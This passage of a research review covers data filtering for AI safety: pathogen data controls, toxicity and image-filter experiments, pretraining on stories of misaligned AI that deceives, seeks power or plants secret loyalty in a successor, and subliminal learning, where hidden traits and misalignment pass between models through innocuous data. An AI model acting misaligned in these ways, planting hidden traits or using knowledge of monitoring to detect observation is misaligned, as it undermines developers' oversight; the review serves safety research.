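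Filtering might work better if outsiders could not get the missing data. Two findings suggest that withholding it would have an effect. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, the model got worse mainly at those families, so it had not made up for the loss by generalizing from the others. Wei and Che's team found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses helped with their close relatives but much less with distant ones.

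*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls of this kind in a framework with five levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Approved scientists could work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems but could not take copies away. Governments would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak.

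The proposal applies mainly to newly created data, so it would do little about the sequences used to undo the filter in the protein study. It assumes that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting new measurements will offer much less protection.

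## Removing toxic content and stories about misaligned AI

Developers filter biology and medical text to limit what a model knows. They also filter out hateful, sexual and violent material, mostly to influence how the model tends to behave. Filtering may be less effective for this second purpose, because a model needs very little information to produce insults.

### Toxic text and later correction

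Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the reverse of toxicity filtering by adding toxic text to a clean corpus. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the cleaned web text used in the deduplication experiments, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text constant.

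The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to be respectful and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which finds the direction in a model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations toward the harmless side as the model writes.

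The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. An automated scorer rated outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100. Prediction error is measured on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
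| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan text made the raw model more toxic. But after any of these corrections, that model was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare the two at a similar error. Both had an error of almost 2.9 when the 4chan model was given medium steering and the clean model strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model's toxicity score was 8.2 and the clean model's was 19.8. The 4chan model lost this advantage on a second set of prompts, where it scored 14.3 and the clean model scored 13.3.

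Li and colleagues explain the result by what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If a concept is rare in the training data, the model may represent it with a direction that overlaps heavily with those of other concepts. When toxicity is represented this way, pushing activations away from it also disrupts unrelated abilities. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew.

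The evidence from language models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognized toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on clean data. The difference was larger in the parts of the network where the classifiers were most accurate, which are the parts that steering uses.

The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text, and above that the steered models became more toxic again. That figure applies to small models and an unusually toxic source, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best percentage for their own models. The result is also less useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the steering and use the more toxic raw model.

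### When the safest data gave a less safe model

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested filtering more directly. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then trained all the models as assistants in the same way, including on examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, almost none of the models complied with such requests.

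The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Such training is unrelated to safety but often weakens refusals. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
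| The same, plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Using only the safest text made the model slightly worse, while each kind of added text made it better. The rewriting kept the facts but changed how the text presented them. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

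Maini and colleagues think the filtered model failed because it had no experience of harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. It may also have failed because such a strict filter removes a lot of history and other factual text, which could make a model worse in general. The test counts compliance, but a model that agrees to explain how to make a weapon may not know how.

### Knowledge and propensity

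*Deep Ignorance* reports further attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than the unfiltered ones. The biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance* had withstood much more fine-tuning, so the paper needed to explain why that filter worked and the other didn't.

They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model learns from a small subset of documents. A propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, does not depend on precise information, so deleting examples of it may leave the model able to behave that way but without the examples it needs to recognize the behavior.

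More than three-quarters of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained some medical text, yet filtering removed much of their models' medical knowledge. This suggests that the number of documents containing unwanted content is not the main factor. Whether a model can reconstruct the unwanted output from the remaining text may matter more. For example, a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out a drug's side effects from unrelated text.

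If this is right, filtering should work best at preventing outputs that require specific information, and adding good examples should change a model's tendencies more than deleting bad ones. Evidence on the first prediction comes from image generators, and evidence on the second comes from stories about AI.

### Filtering images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all unwanted images because it reasoned that it could teach a model more later but could not easily make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rules.

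OpenAI tested the filters by training two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one with the filters and one without. When asked for explicit or violent material, the filtered version generally produced less of it. But it also showed more gender bias. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered one drew almost only men.

A possible reason is that filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, so the ratio of women to men fell by about 9%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* cites the same two possible causes for the next version.

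Instead of putting the deleted images back, OpenAI gave more weight to remaining images of the kinds that filtering had made scarce. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the original dataset or the filtered one, then gave each image the weight

w(x) = P(original | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the original dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training. With these weights, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared shrank to about 1%.

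### Unsafe images from safe training data

OpenAI did not report how much unsafe output its filters prevented. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering on a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator by training versions of it on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They defined "unsafe" by nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm, and had an automated judge label both the training images and the outputs. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe ones.

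With about 8 million training images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe when none of the training images were. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% when 5% were, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. It also made no difference to ordinary users, because harmless prompts produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time with any of the datasets.

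The proportion of unsafe images had more effect than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller dataset also repeated each unsafe image more often. In a separate test, doubling the length of training without changing the proportion had almost no effect.

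The 16.6% of outputs that were still unsafe after filtering could have come from unsafe training images that the judge missed. Friedrich and colleagues therefore kept only images that four judges all considered safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. The original training images had all come from other image generators, so the team also trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that had passed the first judge. That model produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time.

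The model probably combines things it has learned from safe images. A model that can draw a knife, a person and a red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing without having been trained on a picture of one. The part of the system that interprets the prompt also matters, since replacing it with a version designed to ignore unsafe meanings cut the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

The exact rate of unsafe outputs is uncertain, because the four judges' estimates for the filtered model ranged from about 9% to 19%. But all four judges' estimates were higher for models trained on more unsafe images.

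Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no consistent effect on hate or self-harm. This fits the idea that filters work best on specific information. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like from pictures, but an image may be hateful only because of how it combines ordinary things. Drawing nudity on request involves both knowledge and propensity, so the distinction between the two does not explain the difference alone.

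Fine-tuning then reversed much of the benefit. The researchers trained every model further on a small set of attractive photographs that all four judges considered safe. The filtered model's rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%, almost the rate that the model trained on 9.6% unsafe data had before fine-tuning. The rates for the other models trained on about 8 million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the filtered model was still the safest, but by a smaller margin.

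These photographs can't have taught the model unsafe subjects directly. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the photographs made its images more realistic, and that a more capable image generator is better at drawing whatever users request. After an open-weight image model is released, a customer could therefore weaken the filter's effect without intending to.

### Stories about misaligned AI

Web text contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. A language model may learn from them how an AI is expected to behave, and act that way when told it is an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. To test it, they compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

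The first model was the unfiltered one from *Deep Ignorance*, with an updated final phase of training. For the second, the researchers used a word list to remove about 9% of the data, including most discussion of AI and text about sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two models trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

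The test gave each model a situation and two possible actions. In one example, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match the first group of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions matched by the documents | Other questions |
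|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered to remove text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the first group and 18 on the second, which shows that it can change propensities as well as knowledge. But adding good examples worked much better, as it had in *Safety Pretraining*. Combining the filter with the good stories gave about the same result as the good stories alone.

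The evidence that bad stories cause harm is weaker. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% suggests only a slight preference for the aligned action, and the 51% after adding bad stories suggests no preference. The bad stories had no effect on questions that the documents did not match.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from how an AI agent handles a conflict during a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were not capable enough for realistic tests. They also trained each model only once, because each run used about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

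### How far the effect survived later training

The researchers next trained all four models as assistants in the same way, using about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

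After later training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI was, surprisingly, less misaligned than the unfiltered one, though still more misaligned than the model trained on good stories. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that later training can suppress a behavior more easily if the model has a clear representation of it. If so, filtering out every discussion of misaligned AI could make later training less effective.

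The safety examples in the assistant training mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. Training against those last two behaviors might have closed more of the gap. Leading developers also use several kinds of reinforcement learning that the study left out.

Stories about well-behaved AI also worked when added late in pretraining. A model that received them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% for one that received them throughout. A developer could therefore add such stories to an existing model with little extra training, whereas filtering requires retraining from scratch.

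The good stories slightly reduced general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and it fell most in the model that received the stories throughout. The stories also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching. Filters have successfully removed this kind of specific knowledge in other subjects.

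### Traits hidden in harmless data

A developer can filter out bad examples only if those examples are recognizable. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, a broadly misaligned teacher passed its misalignment on to students through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

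### Why a shared origin helps

The original theory relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those weights. Let J be a table that shows how much each output on the training text changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J × d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

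Δ = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The product of the student's change and the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η × ‖J × d‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student's weights either move partly in the teacher's direction or have no net movement along it. The training text does not have to mention the trait.

For example, suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and outputs the number a + 2b. Weight b also controls the model's preference for owls. The teacher's b is higher by 1, so its numbers are higher by 2. Training a student to copy those numbers with a step size of 0.1 raises its a by 0.2 and its b by 0.4, which also increases its preference for owls. In a model with a different origin, the weights that affect numbers might not affect its preference for owls.

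Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the link between owls and particular numbers is mostly accidental, like noise in the network that both copies share. They tested this by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaning. An accidental link would explain why people and other models have found nothing suspicious in the numbers.

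A shared origin now looks helpful but not essential for subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested students and teachers that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. They counted a student as affected if it favored the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students were affected when teacher and student came from the same model, and half of those gained at least 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% were affected, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

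The advantage of a shared origin disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probability for every possible next token instead of from finished text. These probabilities contain much more information than the text. For example, a teacher with a preference for bears may give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in a sentence about something else, which a filter that checks only the sentence would miss.

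### Paraphrases that carry a preference

Most training text is language rather than lists of numbers. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model could pass a preference to another through faithful paraphrases. They told copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had them reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They used a second model to discard any paraphrase that altered the meaning and a word list to remove references to the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

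| Teacher's favorite animal | Increase in the student's preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The increases are relative to students trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favorite animal. The effect was strong for two of the five animals and small or uncertain for the other three.

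Students picked up the preference even when the sentences contradicted it. Teachers that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences describing dolphins as vicious or ugly, and their students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases checked softened the criticism, so softening probably does not explain the result.

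Neither deleting text that praises dolphins nor adding text that criticizes them would have had any effect here. So even though good stories worked in *Alignment Pretraining*, good content may not be able to cancel a hidden signal. But the two experiments differ in many ways, and Gisler and colleagues tested only preferences for animals.

### A brittle effect

Subliminal learning depends heavily on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied student models trained with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The effect was strongest at certain adapter sizes, which differed by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. In the model they used, there was no effect for dolphins, the animal with the strongest effect in the paraphrase test.

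The prompt also had a large effect. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, was the same as in training, and in 12.9% without that prompt. A safety test that uses a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss a trait of this kind.

Tang and colleagues dispute that the effect comes only from LoRA, because they also found it after training all the weights of a small model. They got their strongest results between different Pythia models only after long training that made the student models worse at language in general. For those models, the effect may be weaker in normal use.

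The trait a student model gains most is also often different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 traits at a time, such as 30 favorite colors. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. An attacker would therefore find it hard to plant an exact trait, but a developer who checks only for the teacher's trait could miss a related one.

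Although the effect is brittle, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks that the researchers tried. The paper also presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student models worse at their tasks.

Some developers already train models under conditions that favor subliminal learning. For Beam, Reflection trained one teacher for general ability and another for safety, then combined what they had learned in a single student model, which wrote text and learned from the teachers' assessments of it. The safety teacher started from the same pretrained model. There is no evidence that Beam acquired an unwanted trait this way, but a filter on the text would not reveal one. Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model generated each piece of training data and testing that model directly. A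 developer can also start the student from fresh weights, as Lee and Foote's team did for unlearning. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would weaken subliminal learning when a student trains on finished text. It may not help with training like Beam's, because they found that a shared origin did not consistently strengthen the effect when students wrote the text themselves and learned from the teacher's probabilities.
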